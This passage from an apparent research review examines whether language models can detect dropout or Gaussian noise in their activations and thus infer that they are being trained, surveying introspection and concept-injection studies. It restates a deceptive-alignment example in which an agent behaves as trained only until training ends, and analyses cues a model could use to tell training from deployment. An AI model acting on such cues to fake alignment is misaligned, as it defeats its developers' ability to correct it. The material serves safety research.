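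The idea is older than the dropout experiments. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate it with an agent that is trained to reach corner A of a grid but whose own goal is to reach corner B. The agent makes five runs, and only the first two are training. If it goes to B during training, training changes it so that it goes to A from then on, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs and to B afterwards, it reaches B three times.

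Hubinger and colleagues argue that such deception requires an agent to have a goal that extends beyond the next update, understand what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. For dropout to play a part, the model must also recognise the noise and take it as a sign of training, and the noise must be present when the model's choice matters. The incentive to deceive explains why a model might use a link between noise and training if it had one, but not how it would learn that link, because gradients are computed from the loss and not from the model's interests.

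A clear cue is valuable to such an agent but not indispensable. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot tell which run it is in could still gamble by going to B with a fixed probability q each time. Under the rules of their example, the expected number of visits to B is

q + q(1 − q) + 3q(1 − q)²,

which is highest at q = 5/9, with 1.13 visits. (Their paper gives the best probability as about 0.61, which does almost equally well.) An agent that knew when training had ended would get three. Removing one cue would therefore make deception less rewarding without removing the incentive entirely.

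They also doubt that developers could remove every difference between training and use, since a deployed system meets new problems and may run for longer. Dropout is one of the easier differences to remove, because a developer can train without it.

### What a model could infer from noise

A model that has never experienced dropout in training could still treat it as evidence, if it had beliefs about when noise occurs. Bayes' rule gives the strength of the inference:

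P(training | noise) = P(noise | training) · P(training) / [P(noise | training) · P(training) + P(noise | use) · P(use)]

In the table, the numbers are illustrative, and "use" includes experiments on finished models.

| What the model believes | Noise in training | Noise in use | Prior probability of training | Probability of training after noticing noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout is common in training | 30% | 1% | 50% | 97% |
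| Dropout is rare now, and researchers add noise in experiments | 1.2% | 1% | 50% | 55% |
| Dropout is common in training, but most passes are use | 30% | 1% | 1% | 23% |

In the first row, noise is 30 times as likely in training as in use, so detecting it moves a model from even odds to near certainty that it is in training. In the second row, noise is only 1.2 times as likely in training, so the odds barely change. In the third row, the ratio is again 30, but a model that initially assigns a very high probability to being in use should still rate use as more likely than training after detecting noise.

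The model is equally able to detect noise in all three rows, but its beliefs about machine learning and its own situation differ. A model that relied on older papers and textbooks would be closer to the first row. One that knew how its developers had trained it, and that researchers now test models by disturbing their activations, would be closer to the second.

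## Experiments that apply dropout and noise to models trained without them

Fornasiere and colleagues tested whether models can detect a disturbance in their activations and identify its type. Theirs appear to be the only such experiments using dropout and Gaussian noise.

The first version of their paper, from April 2026, covered four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. A revision in October added Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 24B, Qwen3.8-27B and Seed-OSS-36B, along with a yes-or-no test of detection and more controls. One of the main findings in the first version was that only Qwen3-32B could partly identify the perturbation, but in the revision Qwen3.8-27B could too. The team had also tried five other models, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, but dropped them because the results varied too little to justify the computation needed.

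### How the experiments work

Each prompt contains one or more target sentences, usually taken from Wikipedia. While the model processes a target sentence, the team either applies dropout or adds Gaussian noise to the output of every attention and MLP block. The team applies neither to the rest of the prompt, including the question.

The model can still answer questions about the disturbance because later tokens use the activations of earlier ones through attention. Rubin and colleagues confirmed this. When they blocked all later tokens from attending to the altered sentence, the alteration had no effect on those tokens.

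All the questions are multiple choice. The prompt ends with the start of a reply, "The answer is:", and the team checks whether the model gives the right option the highest probability. The model generates no text, so it cannot reason before answering. Each experiment uses 20 wordings of the prompt and at least 1,000 trials, which keeps the standard error below 1.6 percentage points. Because the models might have memorised the Wikipedia text, the team repeated the experiments with two sets of artificial sentences and found no appreciable difference. Applying dropout at other points in the network also made little difference.

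Because a very weak disturbance has no effect and a very strong one stops the model from understanding the sentence, the team worked out a usable range of strengths for each model. The range runs from the weakest disturbance that affects the model's answers when it has to pick out the disturbed sentence to the point where its accuracy falls below 95% on easy questions about what the sentences say. For Qwen3-32B, the range for dropout is p = 0.18 to 0.54, so the typical disturbance is between 47% and 108% of an activation's size. The later tests use strengths spread across each model's range.

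These ranges changed a lot between versions. Olmo's noise range was σ = 0.01 to 0.66 in the first version and 0.02 to 0.08 in the revision, and its lower limit for dropout rose from 0.10 to 0.26. At least for Olmo, "full strength" therefore means very different amounts of noise in the two versions.

### Finding the disturbed sentence

In the localization test, the prompt contains two copies of the same sentence, labelled A and B. The team disturbs one copy and asks the model which one, without mentioning dropout or noise. The models are right about 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the disturbance, compared with 50% for guessing. In the first version, most models got up to 90% right even with sentences of three tokens, and accuracy stopped improving at around 15 tokens.

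A disturbance might make a model choose the disturbed sentence whatever the question. To check this, the team gave the models two sentences on different topics, disturbed one, and asked about the topics, such as which sentence was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the right answer half the time, so a model that always chose it would have scored 50%. Within the usable range, the models scored at least 95%.

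This control rules out a strong bias towards the disturbed sentence but not a weak one. A weak bias wouldn't change the answer when a model can confidently identify the sentence about animals, but it could decide the answer every time when the model can't tell which copy was disturbed. A stricter control would ask a question with no right answer, such as which of two identical sentences is better written, and check whether the models pick the disturbed one more often.

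The models might also have identified the disturbed sentence by choosing the less probable of the two, if the disturbance lowered the probability they gave to its words. The revision tests this by comparing the probability that each model gives to the second copy with and without the disturbance. Most models give the second copy a higher probability when it is disturbed. The team suggests that the prompt leads them to expect an altered version of the first sentence.

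Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that the models do something more complex than track probability. They speculate that a model may detect how far a sentence's activations are from those normally expected at that point. This would still be anomaly detection, but based on the activations rather than the words.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers some support for the anomaly explanation. In its experiments, researchers added a vector representing a concept to a model's activations, altered the text it was reading, or did neither, and the model had to say which. The models could not reliably tell the two kinds of alteration apart, which suggests that they were sensitive to irregularities in general.

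A general sense that something is odd would do little to help a model tell whether it is being trained, because strange text is common both in training and in deployment. The model would need to recognise that the oddity came from inside the model rather than from the text, and preferably that dropout caused it.

### Saying whether anything happened

The detection test, new in the revision, presents one sentence without an unperturbed copy for comparison and asks whether the user perturbed it. When the sentence is unperturbed, the models wrongly answer yes at most 12.6% of the time. When the perturbation is at full strength, most of them answer yes in at least 66% of trials with dropout and at least 95.9% of trials with noise.

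If half the sentences were undisturbed, a model that only just met all of these limits would be right 77% of the time for dropout and 92% for noise. Noise may seem easier to detect because the team ended both ranges of strengths where comprehension begins to suffer, which doesn't guarantee that the two disturbances are equally large.

Olmo 3.1 32B is an exception. It is good at locating a disturbance but rarely reports one. The team attributes this to a training stage that made the model more likely to answer "no".

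Yes-or-no questions can mislead because, in earlier experiments cited by Rubin and colleagues, altering a model's activations made it more likely to say yes to anything. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore also disturbed sentences and asked yes-or-no questions that had no correct answer. A similar control would help with localization, because it leaves the model without a confident answer.

The detection result conflicts most directly with Ferrara, who found that eight open models performed at chance on a similar question. Possible reasons include differences in model size, differences in how much of the network the experimenters disturbed, and the models' lack of practice at detecting interventions. Ferrara also tested a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to report such interventions. It correctly classified all 100 trials with an intervention and all 100 without, even though the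 interventions used directions that were not in its training.

### Telling dropout from noise

In the identification test, the team disturbs a single sentence with either dropout or noise and asks the model which one it applied. It randomises which option is labelled A and which is labelled B, so a preference for one letter can't help the model.

If a model couldn't tell dropout from noise and called every strong disturbance "dropout", its accuracy would rise with strength on the dropout trials and fall on the noise trials. The team therefore looks for models that improve on both as the strength increases, and finds only two, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B.

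Qwen3-32B very strongly prefers the word "dropout", which makes its results easy to misread. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the model always chose one of the two options.

| Qwen3-32B | Weakest disturbance | Strongest disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Says "dropout" when it is dropout | 95.8% | 99.0% |
| Says "dropout" when it is noise | 95.6% | 85.5% |
| Says "noise" when it is noise | 4.4% | 14.5% |
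| Average accuracy on the two disturbances | 50.1% | 56.8% |

At the weakest setting, the model says "dropout" about 96% of the time whatever the team did, so its average accuracy is no better than guessing. At the strongest setting, its average accuracy is 57%. Its 99% accuracy on dropout is mostly due to its preference for answering "dropout".

At full strength, and assuming equal numbers of each disturbance, the model is right 14.5/(14.5 + 1.0) = 94% of the time when it answers "noise", but only 99.0/(99.0 + 85.5) = 54% of the time when it answers "dropout". The "dropout" answer is the one that would matter for training awareness, and it is barely more accurate than chance.

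However, the preference for "dropout" also hides some of what the model can distinguish. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people perceive something from how readily they report it, provides a correction:

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of noise trials on which the model says "noise", F is the share of dropout trials on which it says "noise", and z converts each share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. At full strength,

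d′ = z(0.145) − z(0.010) = −1.06 + 2.33 = 1.27.

A model with the same sensitivity and no preference for either word would be right 74% of the time. This figure is rough because F may be based on only a handful of trials. The corrected accuracy would be 69% if F were really 2%, and 78% if it were 0.5%.

In the first version, the team also offered Qwen3-32B the words "masking" and "jitter", which mean roughly the same as dropout and noise. The model had almost no preference between them when the disturbance was weak. With strong noise it chose "jitter" 89.6% of the time, and its accuracy on dropout also rose, so its average accuracy must have reached at least about 70%. This is much better evidence that the model can tell the two disturbances apart than the result for "dropout" and "noise".

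### Whether the match could be a coincidence

Two successes among eight models could be luck. Dropout and noise might each push a model's answers towards one of the two words for reasons unrelated to what the words mean. If the directions were random and independent, dropout would push half the models towards "dropout" and noise would push half towards "noise", so we would expect a quarter of the models, or two out of eight, to improve on both.

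The control labels make it unlikely that random pushes explain the result. Fornasiere and colleagues repeated the test on the two Qwen models with 51 other pairs of words, while still applying only dropout or noise. The pairs included other technical terms such as rotation and permutation, placeholders such as X and Y, invented words such as Dorvane and Kenlo, and unrelated words such as vanilla and chocolate. If random pushes were the explanation, roughly a quarter of these pairs should have shown the same pattern. The first version of the paper, which used 50 of the pairs, reported that only synonyms of dropout and noise showed it in Qwen3-32B.

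The controls are limited because the team counts only the model's most probable answer. If a model strongly prefers "permutation" to "rotation", a disturbance could shift the probabilities considerably without changing the answer. In the first version, no strength of dropout or noise made Qwen3-32B switch between those two words. The probabilities would show whether the disturbance had no effect or an effect too small to change the answer.

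The team tested the other six models with only six control pairs each, because none of those models had shown as convincing a pattern with the real labels.

### Teaching the labels in the prompt

Some models can learn from examples to tell dropout from noise. The prompt contains one to nine pairs of disturbed sentences, with one sentence in each pair labelled "dropout" and the other "noise". The model then has to label a new disturbed sentence. Its weights don't change, so any learning comes from the prompt.

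In the first version, Qwen3-32B averaged above 70% across all combinations of strengths when given nine pairs of examples. Qwen3-14B performed at chance without examples but about as well as Qwen3-32B with seven or nine pairs. Evidently it could distinguish the disturbances but needed examples to match each one to the right word. Llama and Olmo improved much less.

Olmo's accuracy reached 75% when dropout was strong and noise weak, but fell to 25%, well below chance, when noise was strong and dropout weak. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that Olmo had learned to associate the word "dropout" with either kind of perturbation, not to distinguish between them. If a model like this also associated dropout with training, it might treat any sufficiently strong perturbation as a sign of training, including noise that researchers add in an experiment.

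The team then swapped the labels in the examples, calling dropout "noise" and noise "dropout". A model that learned the labels from scratch would do equally well either way. Qwen3-32B learned the swapped labels too, but less accurately than the correct ones, and the accuracy gap remained as the number of examples grew.

Qwen3-32B's bias toward the word "dropout" can't explain this gap, because a model that always output "dropout" would score 50% with either set of labels. A tendency to call the stronger disturbance "dropout" can't explain it either. That would favour the correct labels only when dropout was stronger, but they worked better at almost every combination of strengths.

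The control words gave the results expected if the words' meaning matters. Correct labels had the same advantage with "masking" and "jitter", while swapping X and Y made almost no difference. With "rotation" and "permutation", Qwen3-32B did better when the stronger disturbance was labeled with one particular word, although which word differs between the text and the figure caption of the paper's first version. A word can therefore affect the results without describing the disturbance correctly.

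### What the explanations in the prompt may have contributed

The sample prompts in the revised paper explain the labels as well as naming them. For example, they describe dropout as "random neuron dropping", so a model needs no prior knowledge of dropout and only has to match the description to whatever it detects.

This matters most for the comparison with the control labels. The paper prints no identification prompt with control labels, so it is unclear whether X or "rotation" also came with an explanation. If only "dropout" and "noise" were explained, the explanations could account for their better results. If X was explained as "random neuron dropping" and the model still failed, the word itself would seem to matter. The team has published its code, which may contain the answer.

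The first version suggests that the explanations didn't matter much. Its sample prompt offers the bare words "DROPOUT" and "NOISE", and Qwen3-32B's results were nearly the same, with accuracy rising from 96.2% to 99.2% on dropout and from 4.3% to 15.5% on noise. This evidence holds only if the sample prompt is typical of the 20 that the team used.

Explanations could also affect the test with swapped labels. If the final question described dropout as random neuron dropping while the examples labeled it as noise, the prompt would contradict itself. That contradiction might make the model do worse even if it used no prior knowledge.

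Even if the explanations turned out to be essential, we would still need to explain how Qwen3-32B matched a description to a disturbance it had supposedly never encountered. But the result would be weaker evidence about training awareness, because nobody explains dropout to a model while training it. To infer that it was being trained, the model would have to connect the disturbance to dropout without being given a description, and then to what it had learned from text about how dropout is used.

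### How real training would differ

The experiments make the disturbance easier to notice than it would be in training. They disturb one sentence and leave the rest of the prompt clean, so the model can compare the two. Dropout during training applies to every token, including the question and the answer. The model would then have to recognise the disturbance without clean text for comparison, using activations that were themselves disturbed.

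The strengths also differ. Qwen3-32B's usable range starts at 0.18, so the rates of 0.1 to 0.15 that developers have mostly used for language models are too weak for it to pick out the disturbed sentence. In the first version, Qwen3-14B noticed dropout from a rate of 0.04 and Llama from 0.06, but neither could identify it without examples. Disturbing every token might make up for a lower rate, because the model would have much more evidence than a 15-token sentence provides, but nobody has measured whether it does.

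The identification prompts also tell the model that it was perturbed and ask which of two perturbations it was. In the printed examples, the researchers wrote the model's earlier replies, in which it claims to be introspecting carefully. In training, the model would have to think of dropout unprompted, from among everything that might be unusual about a text.

The ban on reasoning could have made the task harder or easier. Writing out its thoughts might help a model weigh the possibilities, and it seems likely to help with the step from "this is dropout" to "I am being trained." But a model could also reason its way to rejecting a correct first impression, for instance by arguing that language models can't perceive their own activations. Fornasiere and colleagues list reasoning among the things they would like to try next.

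### Follow-up experiments

The team also suggested testing quantization, which Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) did in *Anosognosia in LLMs*. The title refers to a neurological condition in which patients don't recognise their own impairment. The researchers rounded the weights of four models, including Qwen3-32B, from 16 bits to 8 or 4. They then asked each model whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantized and how many bits its weights had, using 240 versions of the questions.

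The models could not tell how precise their weights were. With 8-bit weights they answered much as they did with 16-bit weights. Some 4-bit models changed their answers, but not consistently across quantization methods, and Qwen3-32B's answers barely changed. However, a linear probe on the activations could distinguish the three levels of precision almost perfectly at the last token of the prompt, from the first quantized layer onwards.

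Qwen3-32B therefore detects dropout in one sentence but not quantization of the whole network. Quantization changes the weights instead of the activations, and its rounding is fixed, not random. It also affects every token, as dropout does in training, so the model has no clean text for comparison. If that is the main reason for the failure, models may also fail to detect real training dropout. Applying dropout to a whole prompt would test this.

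Izawa and colleagues also trained the models to report their own precision. An adapter trained on all three precision levels learned to do this within about 600 steps. It failed on quantization methods not used in its training, and even on a method it was trained on when the group size (the number of weights that share a scaling factor) changed. It had learned to label particular traces of quantization, but not to recognise quantization in general. If dropout works similarly, a model trained to recognise it at one rate and in one part of the network might not recognise it at other rates or in other parts.

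Rubin and colleagues, who cite the revised paper, ran the most direct follow-up. They also measured how far information about which sentence was altered spreads through a network with random weights. With a very strong alteration, a probe picked out the altered sentence from a list of nine 31.5% of the time immediately after the list, and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens. Without the alteration, it scored about 11%. Detecting a disturbance may therefore require less of a model than it seems, because the network's structure alone spreads the information to later tokens.

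Their alterations are limited evidence about noise, however, because they added the same vector to every token of a sentence, whereas dropout and Gaussian noise disturb each token differently. The vector represented a concept in half the trials and pointed in a random direction in the other half. When they inserted it at layer 6, the model found the altered sentence 42.8% of the time with concepts and 32.6% with random directions. Meaningful changes were somewhat easier to find than meaningless ones, which makes the high scores in LawZero's tests more notable.

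In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) instead trained models to report things that happen inside them during normal operation. Many current models contain sets of small networks called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A typical question is which expert a certain layer ranked highest for a certain word. With 256 experts per layer, a model is unlikely to guess correctly, and ordinary text doesn't reveal the answer. The models learned to answer such questions without losing other abilities. Geiping then tested their situational awareness.

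The same procedure would suit dropout well. Researchers could train a model to report dropout in its activations and then test whether it could describe its situation more accurately, including whether it was being trained. Geiping's questions are about experts and predictions, not dropout or noise.

### The two missing tests

Fornasiere and colleagues asked models whether a sentence had been disturbed, which one and how, but never whether the model was being trained. The early text of the paper, also published on LawZero's website, discusses a possible "training awareness" signal as an implication of the results, but they did not measure it.

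They also did not compare models trained with and without dropout, although they call this comparison a key question. No follow-up published by early December 2026 appears to have run either test.

Researchers could test this with little new equipment by giving Qwen3-32B an ordinary prompt that doesn't mention perturbations and asking whether it is currently being trained or used. They would repeat the question with no disturbance and with several strengths of dropout and Gaussian noise. If the model took dropout in particular as a sign of training, it would more often say it was being trained as the dropout rate rose, and the increase would be smaller with Gaussian noise that did similar damage. If both disturbances had the same effect, the model might only associate training with something being wrong.

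A chatbot probably has a strong prior belief that it is in use, so dropout or noise might shift that belief without changing its most probable answer. Researchers would therefore have to record the probability of each answer. They would also need to ask unrelated questions with equally uncertain answers, such as whether the user is at home or at work, to check that dropout and noise don't just push the model towards whichever answer is normally less probable.

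To compare models, researchers could start with the matched pairs that Liu and colleagues released, or train larger pairs in the same way. It isn't obvious which model in a pair would do better, since training with dropout exposes a model to the disturbance but also rewards the model for damping it.

The two tests would be most informative together. If researchers applied dropout to a model trained without it and the model said it was being trained, it would probably have learned the connection from text, or from fine-tuning that taught it to apply such text to itself. If only models trained with dropout said so, their experience of dropout during training would be the better explanation. If neither kind of model said so, even models that can call the disturbance "dropout" would not be treating it as evidence about their own situation.

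## At which stage of training models become able to report a perturbation

A model learns about dropout from its pretraining text, and fine-tuning shapes how it answers questions about itself. The stage at which it begins to report perturbations is therefore a clue to where the ability comes from. Two teams tested checkpoints of the same model, Olmo 3.1 32B, and their results seem to conflict. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) added vectors that represent concepts and found that the model reported them reliably only after DPO. Fornasiere and colleagues used dropout and Gaussian noise, and found that DPO made the model less likely to report a perturbation.

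### Concept injection

Concept injection means adding a vector that represents a concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it notices. Lindsey developed the test on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for requests about other words. Adding this vector pushes the model towards talking about bread.

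Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. He added the vector at one layer while the model read the question and wrote its reply. A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept, because a model that had already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own words.

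Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect one. Injections also didn't make the model wrongly answer yes more often to unrelated questions.

Random vectors were much harder to notice than concept vectors. Opus 4.1 reported none until they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and then it reported only 9 in 100. Noticing injections also depended on having the experiment explained, and a model in training would have no such explanation. When Lindsey asked without this explanation whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injection.

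Lindsey also tested some base models. They often claimed an injection when there was none, and none of them made more correct identifications than false alarms.

### The dispute over what the reports show

A correct report could come from direct access, meaning that the model uses information about its own activations. It could also come from inference, for example if the changed activations make the model treat the text as unusual.

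The dispute is partly about definitions. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, defend a lightweight definition, under which an accurate report of an internal state counts as introspection if that state caused the report. They drop the contentious requirement that a mind be directly present to itself. This weaker sense is enough for training awareness, because a model that inferred from indirect signs that dropout was on could use the conclusion just as well as one with direct access.

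In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that models hold specific information about an injection. They injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an opening exchange with fixed wording, then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. The model therefore couldn't infer the injection from its own replies, and its activations weren't being perturbed as it answered.

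When asked a plain question, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations, these probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. Decoding the answer at each layer showed that, with the document, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, before the last two or three layers lowered it. A model can therefore answer "no" while its activations contain clear evidence for "yes".

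Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' strongest result is on identification. They had the model pick the injected concept from a list of nine and measured how much its choice revealed about the right answer. A perfect score would be log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, and guessing would score zero. With the best prompt, the model reached 1.66 bits in one of its last layers. It identified programming 99.9% of the time but never identified cats or bread.

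In the same paper, some prompts falsely said that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights towards a concept. With the explanatory document, the model distinguished injected from clean trials 84% of the time under this false description, compared with 70% under the true one. It could tell that something had changed, but it accepted fine-tuning as the explanation at least as readily as the real cause. This doesn't show that a model would conclude that it is being trained, because the prompt suggested the explanation and described fine-tuning that was already over.

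Gaussian noise of the same size as the concept vector produced almost no extra "yes" answers. But concept injection raised the probability of a wrong "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on unrelated questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) avoided this problem by injecting a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asking models which injection was stronger. Models could identify the stronger injection when it was in the first six layers, but not when it was in late ones, and they did better when the strengths were further apart. A general tendency to say yes can't explain these results, because the question wasn't a yes-or-no question.

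Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models detect that something has happened without knowing what. They injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. Qwen3-235B reported detecting up to 53.9% of the injections, depending on the layer, but identified at most 13.9% correctly. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled that concept.

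When the injection stopped just before the reply, Qwen still reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less if the injection was in the middle or late layers. Correct identification therefore seems to depend partly on the vector pushing the model towards the word as it writes. Lederman and Mahowald make the same objection to the list of nine concepts, since an injection could raise the probability of the matching option without the model recognising that the concept was injected.

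The control questions show how suggestible a perturbed model can be. At one setting, Qwen reported feeling its hands in 29% of trials and affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

At other layers, Qwen reported injections in itself far more often than in another model, and an earlier version of the paper presented this as evidence of direct access. The researchers lost confidence in that reading when they found that the prompts about another model were also longer, and that a longer prompt about Qwen itself reduced its reports in the same way. With a short prompt about another model, a gap often remained, so direct access is still possible.

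Dropout and noise avoid one of these problems, because random changes have no meaning that could push a model towards a particular word. The "apple" result still suggests that a model may name a default cause when it detects something it cannot identify. Qwen3-32B's strong bias towards the word "dropout" could be one such default. However, its answers shifted towards the right word as the disturbance grew, which a fixed default would not produce.

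### DPO and reports of injected concepts

Macar and colleagues put Lindsey's question to language models, mostly Google's Gemma 3 27B, and had another language model judge the replies. The released version of Gemma reported 38% of injections on average across 500 concepts, with no false alarms. The base model claimed an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one.

Olmo's checkpoints made it possible to test each stage in between. The base and SFT checkpoints often reported injections in clean trials and did not distinguish these trials from injected ones. After DPO, false alarms fell almost to zero, but the model still reported some real injections.

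To find out what it was about DPO that mattered, they started from the SFT checkpoint and trained it in different ways on the same 5,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, DPO minimises

loss = −log S(β · [log(π(better)/π₀(better)) − log(π(worse)/π₀(worse))]).

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, β controls how strongly the two are compared, and S maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, whereas SFT does not compare answers.

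| Training applied to Olmo's SFT checkpoint | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| DPO with "better" and "worse" assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with "better" and "worse" reversed | −21.8 |
| SFT on the better answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the worse answers | −16.2 |

SFT on the better answers didn't help, even though DPO used the same answers, so training on good answers alone was not enough. The direction of the preference also mattered, since DPO with the preferences reversed gave the worst result.

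The subject of the answers mattered much less. Training only on pairs about mathematics added 7.8 points and training only on multilingual pairs added 14.9, so the model evidently didn't need examples about its own workings. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning creates the ability by rewarding accurate statements about the model itself.

The benefit of DPO disappeared when β was 0.5 instead of 0.1. DPO on Gemma's base model gave +4.6 points at best, compared with +38.2 for Google's released version, so Google's training must have contributed something more.

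### How an injection leads to the answer "yes"

Macar and colleagues traced a two-step circuit in Gemma. They decomposed the output of its MLP blocks into features, each of which responds to a particular pattern in the activations. In the layers just after the injection, hundreds of thousands of features they call evidence carriers become more active as the injection gets stronger. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers. The evidence carriers suppress features in later layers, called gates, which normally make the model more likely to answer "no".

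When the team reset the top gates in injected trials to their values from clean trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the values from injected trials into clean ones, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The most important gate was most active with no injection and became less active when they injected either a vector or its opposite. This pattern was much weaker in the base model, which suggests that later training builds or at least strengthens the gates.

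A circuit that responds to many directions might also respond to dropout or noise, but the team traced it only for injected concepts. If it does, the dropout or noise would have to be strong enough to overcome the model's default answer of "no".

Training a model to refuse harmful requests seems to strengthen its tendency to deny noticing an injection. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%, at a lower injection strength than in the main test. The share of trials in which the model both reported the injection and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Other models improved too, though Olmo's largest gain was only 14.6 points.

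Training a single vector and adding it to the model's activations at every step produced an even larger gain, 75 points, with no false alarms on new concepts. Released models can evidently detect more than they normally report. A chatbot's denial that it is being trained would therefore be poor evidence that it had detected nothing.

### Dropout and noise across Olmo's checkpoints

Fornasiere and colleagues found that even before any fine-tuning, the released Olmo base model could locate a disturbed sentence more often than chance. Every later checkpoint was right more than 95% of the time.

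The ability to report a perturbation appeared late in pretraining. Ten checkpoints from the first and longest phase of pretraining were tested. The untrained network never answered "A" or "B". The following checkpoints did, but they stayed around chance, and accuracy rose only in the last few. The model could answer questions about what the sentences said well before it could locate a perturbation, so the question format did not cause the delay. The last of the ten checkpoints was still less accurate than the released base model, which had gone through two more phases of training on other data and longer texts.

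If other models develop like Olmo, a model pretrained with dropout would be unable to identify a disturbed sentence for most of pretraining. However, the team chose the disturbance strengths using the finished model, and early checkpoints may be more fragile.

The yes-or-no test gave a different pattern. The base model answered at chance with or without a disturbance. After SFT, it answered "yes" more often as dropout or noise grew stronger. DPO then made "yes" answers less common at every strength, and reinforcement learning reduced them a little further.

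Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that DPO raised the amount of evidence Olmo needed before saying "yes", without making it less sensitive to the disturbance. They had suspected that later training taught Olmo to deny disturbances in particular, but DPO reduced "yes" answers even more on questions with no right answer, such as whether a coin the user had flipped landed on heads. It did not reduce them when the correct answer was clearly "yes".

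That conclusion may not hold for weak dropout. In the localization test, the lowest rate that affected the model's choice was about 0.06 for the base and SFT checkpoints but 0.26 after DPO. The detection test used a different range of strengths for each checkpoint, so it didn't compare them at low rates. The usual dropout rates of 0.1 to 0.15 can therefore affect Olmo's choice in the base and SFT checkpoints, but they are below the lowest effective rate after DPO. Developers are also most likely to use dropout during pretraining and SFT.

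### Why the two teams disagree about DPO

The base model couldn't answer a yes-or-no question about its activations in either experiment, but the two sets of results differ on SFT and DPO.

| Olmo checkpoint | Locating dropout or noise | Saying whether there was dropout or noise | Reporting an injected concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Above chance | At chance | Does not separate injected from clean trials |
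| After SFT | Above 95% | "Yes" becomes more common with strength | Does not separate them |
| After DPO | Above 95% | "Yes" becomes less common overall | Separates them, with almost no false alarms |

The form of the answer is probably the main reason. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the probabilities of fixed options, while Macar and colleagues let the model write freely. A habit of saying "yes" doesn't affect the localization test because both options are sentences. A base model may also be bad at replying as an assistant, even if it has the information.

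What the vectors mean seems to matter less, because the Olmo base model that Rubin and colleagues tested could usually pick the altered sentence from a list, whether the vector represented a concept or was random.

The free-answer scores also mix two things, how well a model can tell injected trials from clean ones and how readily it says "yes". Normally a change in readiness alone couldn't turn a negative score into a positive one. A model with any sensitivity would say "yes" more often in injected trials however readily it said it. But the judge had to count incoherent replies as failures to detect, and strong injections can make replies incoherent. Let d′ be the model's sensitivity, c the evidence it requires, k the share of injected trials with incoherent replies, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Then

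- "yes" in clean trials: Φ(−c)
- "yes" in injected trials: (1 − k) · Φ(d′ − c)

The next table keeps d′ at 1.5 and k at one half, and changes only c. These values are invented for illustration.

| "Yes" in clean trials | "Yes" in injected trials | Difference (points) | Similar result in Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | −21 | Reversed DPO, −21.8 |
| 60% | 48% | −12 | SFT checkpoint, −11.5 |
| 1% | 10% | +9 | Released DPO checkpoint, +9.8 |

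A model whose sensitivity never changed could therefore produce scores much like the real ones by becoming more reluctant to say "yes", which would fit the LawZero account of DPO. But this explanation depends on a large share of incoherent replies, and it doesn't explain why the gates in Gemma are so much weaker before fine-tuning. Recalculating the scores without the incoherent replies would show whether DPO improves sensitivity.

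The studies also differ in where the disturbance enters the network. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer, while Macar and colleagues injected vectors at a single layer, usually layer 25 of 64 in Olmo. The position of the layers may matter more than their number, because disturbing only the first third worked slightly better than disturbing all of them. Hahami and colleagues also found that only early injections could be compared, and Rubin's base model did much worse when the vector entered at layer 6 than at layer 0. An early disturbance passes through more attention blocks, so information about it has more chances to reach the tokens of the question.

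Random vectors and dropout are not equivalent. Lindsey and Pearson-Vogel et al. found that models rarely report random vectors, yet most of the LawZero models report Gaussian noise in nearly every trial at full strength. LawZero drew new random numbers for every token and layer, whereas a fixed random vector shifts many tokens in the same direction and may be easier for later layers to ignore. The strengths also differed, since LawZero increased the noise until the models began to misunderstand the sentence.

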